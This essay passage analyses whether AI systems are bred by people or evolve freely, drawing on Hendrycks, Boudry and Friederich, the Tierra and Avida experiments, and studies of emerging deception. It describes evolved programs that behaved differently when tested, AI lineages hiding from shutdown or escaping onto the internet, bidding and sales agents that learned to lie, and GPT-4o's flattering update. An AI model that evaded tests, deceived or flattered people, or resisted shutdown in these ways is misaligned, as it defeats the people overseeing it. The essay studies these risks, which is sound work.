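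Hendrycks goes too far, however, when he says that anyone who wants to consider only artificial selection must show that AI systems adapt slowly, vary little or face little competition. Those conditions would make selection weak, but Boudry and Friederich's argument doesn't require weak selection. Selection can be strong and still favour obedience, as it does when a strict dog breeder decides which dogs to breed. Hendrycks also needs the premise that the people choosing between AI systems will prefer the less restrained ones. He asserts this when he writes that the desire for performance outweighs the economic incentives for safety. Boudry and Friederich doubt it, because those people also care about reputation, regulation and what customers want.

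Rivalry between states is a harder case, since customers have little influence over it. Boudry and Friederich answer that even a hostile government wants AI that obeys its programmers, and would gain nothing from killer robots that turn on their makers. Governments probably do want obedient AI. But the commanders in Hendrycks's military example risk losing control even though they don't want to lose it.

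### Aviation and nuclear power

Competition does not always reward carelessness. Airlines compete hard for customers, yet flying has become much safer over the decades. Boudry and Friederich attribute this to better engineering, regulation and passengers, who avoid airlines they think are dangerous. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, the airline paid legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

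Hendrycks also uses aviation as an example. He notes that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent over twenty years, and he credits the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve a new aircraft before it enters service. He recommends similar rules for AI. So the two sides agree that regulation can make a competitive industry safe, but they disagree about whether AI will become safe without much more regulation.

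Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, even counting its accidents and waste, although early critics expected competing operators to erode safety standards. The record on nuclear weapons is more mixed. Some governments used civilian programmes to support military ones, while others agreed to give up weapons in return for help with civilian power.

These two industries became safe for different reasons. An airline's customers are on board when its planes crash, so they have a strong reason to avoid a careless company. People who buy electricity can rarely tell which reactor it came from, and the victims of an accident may not be customers at all. Much of the pressure on nuclear operators came from the public's fear of radiation, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and from the strict rules that followed. A company whose agent breaks the law without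 getting caught is more like a nuclear operator than an airline, because the company keeps the profit while other people bear the harm. Customers will therefore probably do less to make AI safe than they did for aviation, and regulators will need to do more. Rules that bind every company would also weaken Hendrycks's argument about rivals, because they would reduce the lax agent's advantage everywhere at once.

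Both industries could also survive disasters and learn from them. Hendrycks quotes the saying that aviation regulations "are written in blood" and wants AI regulations to come before the accidents. If the danger is a permanent loss of control, people could not write the rules afterwards.

Boudry and Friederich concede two more ways in which AI differs. The first is that it has so many uses. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, and can check for each. A general AI system might help someone make a biological weapon, let a small group seize power, or take over computing resources itself, and regulators may not think of every danger in advance. Boudry and Friederich answer that broad use also exposes a system to many kinds of testing, all by people with some foresight, and they see no reason why this would favour selfishness. Their answer covers any trait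 that at least one test can detect, but not a trait that helps a system look good in every test, which becomes more useful to the system as the number of tests grows.

The other difference is that the engineers who build a large model often can't explain or predict what it does. Boudry and Friederich reply that plant and animal breeders were in the same position for most of history. Those breeders knew nothing about DNA, and their work sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. Even today, some plant breeders bombard seeds with radiation and keep whatever grows well. Breeders who work this way don't understand what produces the traits they select, but they still choose those traits for human purposes.

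Opacity also led Müller and colleagues to distrust tests of outward behaviour in their July 2026 reply to Boudry. Boudry agreed that relying on such tests was somewhat risky but repeated that all breeders did so until recently. Breeding is a weaker precedent than he suggests. People harmed by eating a poisonous potato soon know about it. An AI system with some understanding of its own situation might also recognize a test and behave differently in it, which a potato can't do. Boudry and Friederich themselves describe strong commercial incentives to build such systems, because they would be more powerful.

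### Many users, many breeders

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, objects that Boudry and Friederich assume central control over copying and variation. A company loses that control once it publishes a model's weights or an agent template, which is a ready-made set of instructions and tools for setting up an agent. Users, hobbyists and competitors can all alter these cheaply and pass them on. Boudry quotes Müller, Steels and Szathmáry as writing that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

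Boudry answers that most breeding has always been like this. Thousands of farmers and owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central programme, each following their own preferences and often not meaning to create anything new. He adds that a variety of breeders makes one type of AI, such as a selfish and domineering one, less likely to take over everywhere, and points to the many directions in which people have bred dogs.

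Many people choosing is different from nobody choosing, but people can choose every copy without anyone choosing the overall result. Darwin called this unconscious selection and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. It happens when people keep their best animals with no intention of changing the breed. Boudry and Friederich describe this middle category but make little use of it, although it fits downloadable models well. A developer who picks the fastest model that will run on a cheap computer isn't trying to shape the future of AI, but thousands of such decisions may shape it anyway. Breeders can also get traits they didn't intend, as when they selected bulldogs for flat faces and left many of them struggling to breathe.

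*Darwin's LLMs*, a Substack essay by bturtel, takes this idea further, arguing that selection acts on traits and patterns of weights that make a model more likely to be copied, rather than on whole models. These patterns don't need to be able to reproduce on their own, just as a parasite can depend on a host that other genes have built. Against this kind of view, Boudry and Friederich argue that it is simpler to say people breed cocker spaniels because they like floppy ears than to say the spaniels' genes manipulate people by making the dogs cute. Their argument works for any trait that breeders notice and want, but less well for a trait that spreads because nobody notices it, since no one's preference for that trait explains its success.

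Boudry's argument from variety also has a limit, because people with different aims still select for the traits they all want. Dogs differ enormously in size and shape, but nearly all breeds tolerate people because nearly all breeders wanted that. Similarly, most people who choose an AI system want it to be capable, cheap and obedient to them. Selecting for obedience should make AI less likely to rebel against its users, but it could also help users who want to do harm.

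The number of breeders also affects whether anyone can undo a mistake. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it quickly, but it can't retrieve published weights from everyone who has downloaded them. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three authors want human control over the reproduction of AI to be centralized, "absolute and complete". Open weights don't meet that standard, even if everyone who copies them chooses carefully. Boudry's historical comparison shows that breeders have never had such strict control over plants or animals, but it doesn't show that looser control would be enough for AI.

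### When later users undo the taming

Müller and colleagues also argue that a model goes through several rounds of selection, and that the company that made it controls only the first. The company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then keep whichever versions hold people's attention or get past its filters, and criminals may keep the versions that are best at attacking computers. Selfish traits could return in these later rounds.

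Boudry accepts that this can happen but sees it as directed selection, in which people with bad aims breed AI for traits they value, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He objects to calling the traits "selfish" because the purposes behind them are human.

This is a fair point about causes, and it matters for policy because a government can fine a tobacco company but has no one to fine if natural selection is the cause. As a reply to the objection, though, it concedes the main claim that early taming may not last. The comparison with cigarettes is also incomplete, because cigarettes can't get better at evading their makers, while an AI system bred to evade other people's filters might well become harder for its own breeder to supervise.

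Selection by users can undo selection by a company's tests. Suppose the tests block half of all lax variants and no strict ones, and users then copy each lax variant that gets through three times as often as a strict one. Over both rounds, a lax variant leaves 1.5 times as many copies as a strict one (0.5 × 3), so lax variants spread despite the tests. The company would have to block more than two thirds of them to reverse this. The numbers are invented, but the effects of the two rounds multiply whatever the numbers are, so a company that knows only the effect of its own tests can't tell whether lax variants are becoming more or less common.

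The effect builds up over generations only if the variants that users favour become the parents of later ones. In most animals, a change in a skin cell dies with the animal, and only changes in the eggs or sperm reach the next generation. Boudry and Friederich list this separation as one of the features that make a population more Darwinian. A company's chatbot has a similar separation, because a customer's prompt does not affect the next model unless the company trains on that conversation. Open models lack this separation, because anyone can alter one and publish the result for others to build on. The argument that the effect builds up is therefore much stronger for open models and shared agent templates than for a chatbot that never leaves its company's servers.

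### Chess programs and general agents

In their third argument, Müller and colleagues say that farmers selected for traits that did not affect people's ability to control the animal or plant, such as the taste of milk or the size of a corn stalk. AI companies, they argue, are selecting for intelligence, thereby "closing the very gap that enables human control".

This account of farming is too simple. People also bred dogs for temperament, which made them much easier to control. But no breeder ever produced a dog that could outwit people. The gap in intelligence stayed wide, so we can't learn from animal breeding what happens when it closes.

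Boudry uses chess programs as an example. People have been selecting them for greater strength for decades, and they are now far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control than they used to be. He concludes that a desire for dominance doesn't come automatically with greater ability. Either somebody has to program it or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

Hendrycks uses the history of chess programs to argue the opposite. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched more than 200 million moves a second according to rules that people had written and could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing millions of games against itself. It could have beaten Deep Blue easily, and it learned other games too, but nobody could inspect it to find out why it chose a move.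 Chess programs remained easy to switch off, but they became harder to understand, and understanding a machine helps people control it. Boudry uses "control" to mean that the program doesn't resist its users, while Hendrycks uses it to mean that people can understand and predict what the program will do.

Chess is a good counterexample to the claim that any increase in ability brings a wish to dominate, but Boudry's own earlier paper with Friederich explains why it is a poor guide to general agents. They describe a chess program's goal as narrow and short-sighted, and note that the program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. That lack is what makes chess programs so harmless, but Boudry and Friederich predict that companies will have strong incentives to build systems that do have such a conception.

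Skill at chess doesn't help a program get around the controls that people place on a computer. Even an unbeatable chess program can only suggest legal moves. Companies breed general agents for writing software, finding security flaws and planning long tasks, which are the same skills an agent would need to get around restrictions. When models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organizations' systems during tests in 2026, they did something no chess program could do, however strong, and they didn't need a desire for power to do it. Müller and his co-authors can therefore be right about the shrinking gap even if Boudry is right about desire.

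Boudry has since given a better argument than the one from chess. He distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which persist in every setting and include self-preservation, from the goals that people give to software, which last only as long as the task. A language model does nothing until someone prompts it. He also quotes the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who points out that a single AI system may consist of dozens of models that start up for brief jobs and then stop, with no lasting entity whose survival could be at stake. This real difference from animals should lower our expectation that an AI will scheme for its own sake. The argument is less reassuring as developers build agents that run for longer, keep their memories and pursue a goal through many steps.

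In their July reply, Müller and colleagues added that usefulness trades off against controllability. An agent that asks permission before each action is easy to supervise but slow, and one with free access to its owner's accounts gets more done. Even a breeder who values obedience may therefore give up some control to get better work. This trade-off is easier to manage than a hidden change in a model's character, because permissions are written down and the owner can withdraw them. But an owner who withdraws them gets less work from the agent, and is at a greater disadvantage if competitors don't do the same.

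A fairer test than chess would measure whether successive generations of general agents become harder to stop, correct or confine as they become more capable. If they did not, Boudry's optimism would be much better supported.

### Placing a real system on the scale

Rana and Singh find the distinction between breeding and open ecosystems useful but warn that it will be hard to use in governance until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. Part of the difficulty is that the distinction combines two things, whether anyone chooses which variants spread and whether people can stop the copying, and either can be true without the other.

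| | People can stop the copying | People can't stop the copying |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone chooses which variants spread** | A company's own chatbot | Published weights that many people alter and share; an escaped AI that designs its own successors |
| **Nobody chooses** | Simulated creatures competing inside a laboratory's computers | Feral AI that copies itself, varies and competes across the internet |

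The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes simulated agents that evolved to travel long distances to gather resources, although the researchers gave them no explicit goal or reward. The researchers didn't direct the selection, but they could end it by switching off the computer.

Boudry and Friederich give the example of an escaped AI that designs its own successors. They point out that if it planned its own development, its evolution would not be blind, and they take this as a reason to think that natural selection will matter less in future. Whether its evolution was blind or planned might not matter much to the people who had lost control of it.

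Six questions help to place a real system in the table, and to show whether it is moving towards the bottom right.

1. Who can start a new copy, and can anyone refuse? If an agent can rent a computer and install itself there, its owner has already given up part of the control that defines domestication.

2. Who decides which variants get more copies, and by what standard? A safety team that compares two versions is choosing deliberately. A program that automatically gives more work to whichever agent earned most last week applies a standard that people set, perhaps without considering what else it would reward.

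3. Can the people who choose observe the traits that matter? They may see speed and price clearly and have no way of seeing how an agent behaves when nobody checks its work.

4. What does it cost to reject a variant that performs better but is less restrained? If the cost is a slightly lower profit, people still have a real choice. If it is bankruptcy or military defeat, competition is making much of the choice for them.

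5. Do changes that users make reach later generations? They do when other people build on an altered model, and usually don't when a chat session ends.

6. Can anyone withdraw the whole lineage? A company can withdraw a model that exists only on its own servers. No one can do so once copies are in thousands of private hands.

People may select some parts of a system while open competition selects others. Moltbook is a discussion site, similar to Reddit, where tens of thousands of AI agents post messages. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, calls it the first "agent ecology" to combine scale with the messiness of the real world. People set up the agents and can shut them down, so the agents are near the directed end of the scale, but their posts are further from it. Some agents post analyses of what the ten most popular posts have in common, which any agent that reads them can use to write posts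 that spread. If an agent then saves a popular post's advice in its own instructions and repeats it elsewhere, the advice has been copied without any person choosing it.

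## Why undirected selection tends to favour selfish behaviour

When nobody chooses which AI systems to copy, a variant spreads if it leaves more copies than its rivals, regardless of how this affects others. A breeder can keep an obedient system even if it multiplies slowly, but without a breeder, obedience spreads only where it leads to more copies.

Selection can favour killing the young of rivals, as it does in lions. A lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate, so a male who kills another male's cubs can father his own sooner. Hendrycks cites an estimate that a quarter of cub deaths happen this way. A gene that made males care for every cub would become less common as the killers' genes spread, without any lion intending it.

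### Survival, resources and deception

Selection tends to favour self-preservation because a system that no longer runs can't copy itself. Suppose each copy of an unsupervised agent makes one new copy every ten days on average, and people find and shut down 10 per cent of the copies each day, so the population stays about the same size. If people shut down only 5 per cent of some variant's copies each day, perhaps because it hides better, that variant grows by 5 per cent a day and doubles in about two weeks, even though it copies itself no faster.

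Selection preserves lineages, and it preserves individuals only when that helps the lineage. Boudry and Friederich accept that self-preservation and gathering resources raise fitness in nearly all circumstances. Their exceptions are social insects that die defending the hive and parents who risk their lives for their offspring. An AI agent with a backup on another machine may likewise gain little by resisting shutdown. We should therefore expect undirected selection to favour agents that make spare copies over agents that only try to keep running on one computer.

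Copying also takes computing time and storage, and when these are scarce, one lineage can use more only if others use less. A lineage can cope with scarcity by getting more resources or by needing fewer. Hendrycks stresses getting more, but in the digital experiments below the winners were often the smallest programs.

Selection can favour deception only if something that responds to signals also affects what gets copied. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with small wheeled robots that carried blue lights. The robots scored points for finding food and avoiding poison, both marked by red lights that looked different only from close up. When some robots evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to turn on their blue lights near the poison. In other runs, robots lit up after finding food but then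 drove behind it, where the others couldn't see the light. The researchers chose the scoring, so selection was not fully undirected, but they had not asked for false signals. Such signals are also limited, because once most blue lights mark poison, a robot does better to ignore them.

According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider selfish behaviour the default wherever things multiply, vary, inherit traits and compete in an open ecosystem. The NESS (2026) quotes their claim that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception". But ants, bats and people also evolved, and they cooperate. Whether AI systems would cooperate with people depends on how cooperation evolves.

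### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s when natural selection favours paying a cost to help someone else. A gene for helping spreads if

r × b > c

Here b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help, c is the number the helper loses by giving it, and r is their relatedness. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines r as the probability that a gene picked from the helper also exists in the recipient because both inherited it from a common ancestor. It is a half for full siblings and an eighth for first cousins.

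Suppose a gazelle that gives an alarm call has one fewer offspring on average, because the call draws a lion's attention, but the call lets one other gazelle have three more. If the other gazelle is a full sibling, r × b is 1.5, which is more than 1, so calling spreads. If it is a cousin, r × b is only 0.375, and calling dies out. The rule also explains how a worker ant can be sterile. According to *Evolution of Cooperation*, the worker's genes reach the next generation through the queen she helps.

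Under Hamilton's rule, kin selection favours helping only when the ratio of cost to benefit is less than relatedness (r). Hendrycks reverses this and writes that the ratio must be greater than relatedness, which would make AI systems *more* likely to sacrifice themselves for people, to whom they are unrelated. The correct rule supports his conclusion. If r is zero, no benefit to a person can make up for a cost to the AI. Between exact copies of an agent, r is 1, so selection favours any help whose benefit to the recipient exceeds its cost to the helper.

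His claim that AIs will have far more kinship with one another than with us is weaker. The rule depends on whether helper and recipient inherited the same tendency to help, not on general resemblance. Two copies of an agent share that tendency, but agents from rival companies may not, even if they run on the same chips and learned from much of the same text. Kin selection would therefore lead members of a lineage to help one another, but it gives no reason to expect AI systems in general to do so.

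### Reciprocity, reputation and groups

*The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* sets out five mechanisms of cooperation described by the biologist Martin Nowak, one of which is kin selection. Hendrycks discusses three of the other four and argues that each would exclude people from the cooperation.

In direct reciprocity, one individual helps another and gets help back later. In the simplest models, this benefits the helper if the chance of meeting again is greater than the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. If the gain is three times the loss, that chance must be more than a third. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will stop benefiting from reciprocity with people once they are far more capable than us, noting that we rarely cooperate with ravens. Lower ability alone doesn't rule out exchange, since a surgeon who types faster than a typist may still hire one to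 save time. But an AI system that can copy itself could give that work to a copy. People would then have to offer something another copy couldn't, such as access to electricity or to a building they control.

In indirect reciprocity, individuals with a reputation for being helpful attract help from others. This protects people as long as their opinion of AI systems affects which ones get copied. Hendrycks expects AI systems would come to care only about their reputation with one another. Even then, an agent that cheated people might lose the trust of other agents, but only if cheating people was a good sign that it would cheat agents too.

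Group selection favours cooperation when groups of cooperators outcompete other groups faster than cheats spread inside them. Chimpanzees are generous within their troop and vicious towards other troops. Hendrycks expects all-AI groups to beat mixed groups unless people add something of value. People currently do, because every group of AI agents depends on them to build and maintain its computers.

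Hendrycks does not discuss the remaining mechanism, network reciprocity, in which cooperators do well because they cluster together and deal mostly with one another. Unless people belong to the cluster, it protects them no better than the other mechanisms do. Tumour cells, for example, can cooperate with one another while they kill the patient.

Hendrycks therefore argues more convincingly that these mechanisms could exclude people than that they would unite AI systems. He partly accepts this, warning that evolution could leave AIs "locked in perpetual conflict". Warring AI lineages might be no safer for people than united ones.

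### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a computer world in which programs copied themselves and competed with no set target. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he started it with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Programs took turns on the processor, and the system occasionally flipped a bit, causing mutations. When the memory was about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that made the most errors. A program could read and run its neighbours' code but couldn't overwrite it.

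Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions the system carried out. In one case, a single mutation made a program treat a marker in its middle as the one at its end, so it copied only its first 45 instructions. The offspring lacked the code for copying but could run that of a nearby program, and because the offspring was so short, it reproduced faster than its host.

Resistant programs of 79 instructions then took over some runs. When Ray put the parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and died out. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite later overcame this resistance, although fourteen other variants of the same length failed. Other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran their code, they took over its processor and used it to copy themselves, eventually driving the parasites extinct.

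The survivors were now closely related, and cooperation evolved, as expected from Hamilton's rule. These cooperators had 61 instructions and could reproduce only beside a similar neighbour. Cheats with 27 instructions then settled between them and captured the processor as it passed from one cooperator to another.

Nobody designed any of these strategies, but Ray's settings affected them. He studied the ecology of parasites in detail only in runs that favoured small programs. According to the University of Delaware Messenger, the smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. When Ray gave programs processor time in proportion to their length, which removed the advantage of being small, the population eventually shifted to programs of 400 to 800 instructions. Whoever builds the environment therefore affects which traits spread, even when selection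 is undirected.

### Playing dead in Avida

Avida is a later system of the same kind, in which programs can run faster by performing computing tasks. One of its creators, Charles Ofria, wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without the distraction of organisms that reproduced faster. According to Lehman and colleagues, he made the system pause at every mutation, measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

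Speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, which differed from those in the main environment. The organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test inputs, so they passed the test and then reproduced quickly back in the main population.

Ofria changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main environment. This helped, but speeds still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of appearing slow in the test, and if it survived, it could benefit from the task afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking speeds along each lineage in the main environment and deleting any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

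Boudry argues that an account of deception is Darwinian only if deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations, and their deceptiveness is inherited and useful in the environment where selection takes place. The Avida organisms met this standard without having any intentions. The experiment also mixed the two kinds of selection. The organisms competed freely for space, but Ofria used a test to decide which mutants could join the competition, and that test made it worthwhile for them to hide their speed.

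### From small programs to large models

These experiments show that parasitism and something very like deception can evolve without intelligence, and that a test can select for organisms that do well only on the test. Monitoring organisms where they lived worked better than testing them elsewhere, which suggests a remedy.

These examples don't show how often this would happen among AI agents. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection of surprises, so it leaves out experiments in which nothing odd happened. A program of 80 instructions can also go through thousands of generations with little computing power, whereas a large model needs a lot of memory and expensive hardware to run.

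Ray designed his programming language so that programs often still worked after a mutation. In ordinary machine code, he wrote, almost any random change produces a program that doesn't work. This is a good reason not to expect normal software to evolve as Tierra did, but it applies less to agents that run on written instructions, because a prompt usually still works after a few words change.

Today's models also start out differently from Ray's ancestor, which only copied itself, because they have been extensively trained to be helpful. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay makes a similar point about feral dogs, which still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Inherited tameness could make an escaped AI lineage safer for a while, but the example of feral dogs doesn't show how long it would last under strong selection.

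Finally, Ray kept his organisms on a simulated computer, where they were only data. He feared that machine code evolving on real computers could produce viruses that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. Tierra therefore provides no evidence about whether an evolving program could escape onto real machines or survive there.

### Two meanings of "selfish"

In biology, behaviour can be selfish without any selfish intention. In everyday English, selfish people put their own wants before other people's. Boudry and Friederich adapt the everyday meaning to AI, calling a system selfish if it wants to go on existing, and perhaps to reproduce, regardless of what its designers want. The same act can be selfish in the biological sense and unselfish in the everyday sense. For example, a worker ant that dies for her colony is unselfish in the everyday sense, but her genes still benefit.

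Hendrycks extends the biological meaning of "selfish" a long way. He writes that when an AI automates a task and leaves a person without a job, this is often selfish behaviour without any intent. By that standard steam drills were selfish too, since they spread by doing the work of men with hammers. But a steam drill doesn't resist when someone turns it off. A program that replaces an accountant needn't resist either, and it may spread precisely because it does what its owner wants.

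His conclusion relies on the everyday meaning of "selfish". He predicts that the most influential AI agents will be selfish and so have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". This doesn't follow from biological selfishness, which involves no motivation. If "selfish" describes every system that takes over a job, selfish AI is already common, but calling it selfish gives us no evidence about whether it would turn against us.

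If selection is undirected, and if evading deletion or misleading people helps an AI system leave more copies, those behaviours will tend to spread whether or not the system wants anything. They can do serious harm without any ill intent, as crop pests do. Asking whether a lineage is getting harder to remove, or taking more resources, is therefore more useful than asking whether it is selfish.

The most frightening possibility Hendrycks raises is that AIs might *intend* to act selfishly. He says this would make the danger especially great because, unlike radiation from a damaged reactor, they could anticipate our countermeasures. Natural selection has produced creatures with selfish intentions, including us, so it might do the same with AI. But this is a further claim, and a lineage of programs that spreads without intending to, as a weed does, wouldn't be evidence for it. *An Overview of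 Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) is more cautious, saying only that selection among AIs "may lead to selfish traits".

### When undirected selection produces partners

Flowers and their pollinators help each other although nobody bred them to. Such mutualism, in which both sides gain, can last if helping is only a small burden or if each side can withhold help from a partner that cheats. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity and generalized reciprocity decision rules*, a study of reindeer that suckle one another's calves, lists two other routes to cooperation. Help may be a by-product of what an individual does for itself, or others may enforce it.

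The strongest partnerships arise when neither side can reproduce without the other. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) describes how independent entities can join into a new unit and share a reproductive fate. The mitochondria in our cells descend from free-living bacteria and now pass from mother to child, so they do badly if we do. An AI system would be in this position only if it could not multiply unless the people it served did well, which is not true of a system that can exhaust one customer and move on to the next.

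Tierra offers mixed evidence. Ray split the ancestor program into two programs, of 46 and 64 instructions, that could reproduce only together, and they formed a stable partnership. He didn't know whether such pairs had ever evolved on their own, whereas parasites evolved repeatedly. But the parasites harmed their hosts only by competing with them, and they helped other programs survive. When Ray ran 20 sizes of program together without parasites, eight sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with one parasite added, 16 sizes remained, counting the parasite.

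Helpfulness that puts the helper at a disadvantage can also survive if it is hard to lose. In Aevol, another simulation that Lehman and colleagues describe, organisms could release a substance that benefited their neighbours. Researchers kept the disadvantage of releasing it small until the behaviour evolved, then increased it. Most populations soon stopped helping, but some continued every time the researchers reran the stage with the larger disadvantage. In these populations, the genes for helping often overlapped with genes needed for metabolism, so a mutation that stopped the helping usually did other damage too. Helpfulness in an AI lineage would be similarly durable if a variant couldn't lose it without also losing the ability to compete.

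### When parasites become milder

Selection favours parasites that spread well, and harm to the host matters only through its effect on spreading. Suppose a mild strain reaches a new host every ten days and its host lives for 100 days, so each infection leads to ten more. A harsher strain reaches a new host every five days but kills its host after 30, so each infection leads to only six. The mild strain wins in the long run, when uninfected hosts are scarce. If the harsher strain's host lived for 60 days instead, each infection would lead to twelve more, and the harsher strain would win.

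Early in an outbreak, however, while uninfected hosts are plentiful, the harsher strain spreads faster, even though it would lose later. In the first 30 days it reaches six hosts, while the mild strain reaches three. An AI lineage that had just escaped onto the internet might be in this position, with many vulnerable computers and few competitors.

How much a parasite harms its host also depends on how it spreads. The lancet liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats it. The fluke enters its next host this way, so selection doesn't favour flukes that spare the ant. Inside a cow, the fluke does better if the animal lives, because the cow keeps spreading its eggs. Similarly, an AI agent running secretly on a company's servers might last longest by using little computing power, while one that could move to a new machine within minutes would benefit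 less from doing so. A milder agent would do less damage to each computer but would also be harder to find.

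## What training, markets and users select for today

Most AI systems today spread because people choose them, so their traits depend on what those choices reward. Training reinforces answers that score well, businesses deploy models that bring in customers, and users rate answers, cancel subscriptions and complain when a favourite model disappears. Even when people make all the choices, a trait they didn't want can spread if it raises scores or sales.

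Most experiments on this question changed one model or agent at a time, which is adaptation rather than evolution. They still matter for the argument about evolution because companies tend to copy what succeeds.

### Sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience of 20 fictional people played by another model, GPT-4o mini. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two messages at a time, the audience picked a favourite, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

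Training helped a little. Models with the training won between 50.1 and 57.5 per cent of contests against the same models without it, where 50 per cent is a tie. GPT-4o then checked each model's messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The table gives the share of messages it flagged before and after the second version of the training. The last column averages the results for both models and both versions of the training in a repeat of the experiment with a different simulated audience.

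| What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen | Llama | Average relative change with another audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +18% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +19% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 0% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | −6% |
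| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +9% |

With the first audience, nine of the ten rates went up, although the models were told to stay truthful. Many of the false claims were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The paper's headline figures are less reliable than they look because its summary pairs results from different versions of the training or different models. It reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the version of the training that produced that sales gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent. For elections, it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's disinformation figure.

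Large percentage increases can also reflect only a few messages. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57 per cent under the simpler training, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about fifteen. When GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, its count varied between seven and eleven.

Dishonesty and success also did not always rise together. Those extra false pitches came from a model whose sales had hardly improved, and Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Training the model on its own messages, whichever ones were chosen, might have made it less accurate. Researchers could test this by training another copy on randomly chosen messages and checking whether its error rate rose as much.

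El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases. So the skill carried over from simulated customers to human ones. But the participants were comparing whole descriptions, so we can't tell whether the false claims attracted them. El and Zou point out that real customers, unlike the simulated ones, can check a claim elsewhere and punish a seller who made it up.

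The study gives moderate support to the claim that rewarding a model for popularity can make it less truthful, even when no one asks for that. The increases in exaggerated selling and populism held up best when the audience changed. In absolute terms, the increases were mostly small.

### Agents that bid and bargain

One side should gain more from lying when it knows something the other can't check. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) created 50 scenarios for *Evolving Deception* in which two AI agents bid for a client's contract. Each agent had a private description of its real abilities, and the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders wrote. A second copy of GPT-4o, which could see the private descriptions, counted the lies. After a bidding session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

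When the agents had no guidance about honesty, all six models won more often after the rewrite. GPT-5 went from winning 6 per cent of its bids to 48 per cent. The share of turns containing a deception also rose in every model, by between 12 and 20 percentage points. But between 84 and 94 per cent of sessions already contained at least one falsehood in the first round, before the models had learned anything.

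Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term from biology for a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. Their experiment didn't test this, because each agent revised its instructions once and there was no population in which honest and deceptive agents left different numbers of copies.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how an honest bidder would have fared. Some agents received guidance to be truthful, and Gemini then won every contract, but it still deceived in about 40 per cent of its turns. By the paper's measure, it made more separate false claims per session than the agents without guidance, concentrated in fewer turns.

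*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that bargaining agents trained only for profit became more deceptive, without any reward for deception. Their language stayed bland, but their offers were deceptive and went beyond the point where the other side should have walked away. When the agents trained against each other, the two sides together ended up worse off. Another language model could routinely detect the deception, so marketplace operators could act on it if they chose to.

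In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), training that rewarded honest outcomes made a model lie less often. A short run of a different training method changed the rate by only about two points whichever way the researchers set the reward, too little to distinguish from chance. Market operators can also change which behavior is rewarded. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes reputation penalties for AI sellers, which operators could set without altering the models.

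### The flattering GPT-4o update

The best-documented case outside the laboratory began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

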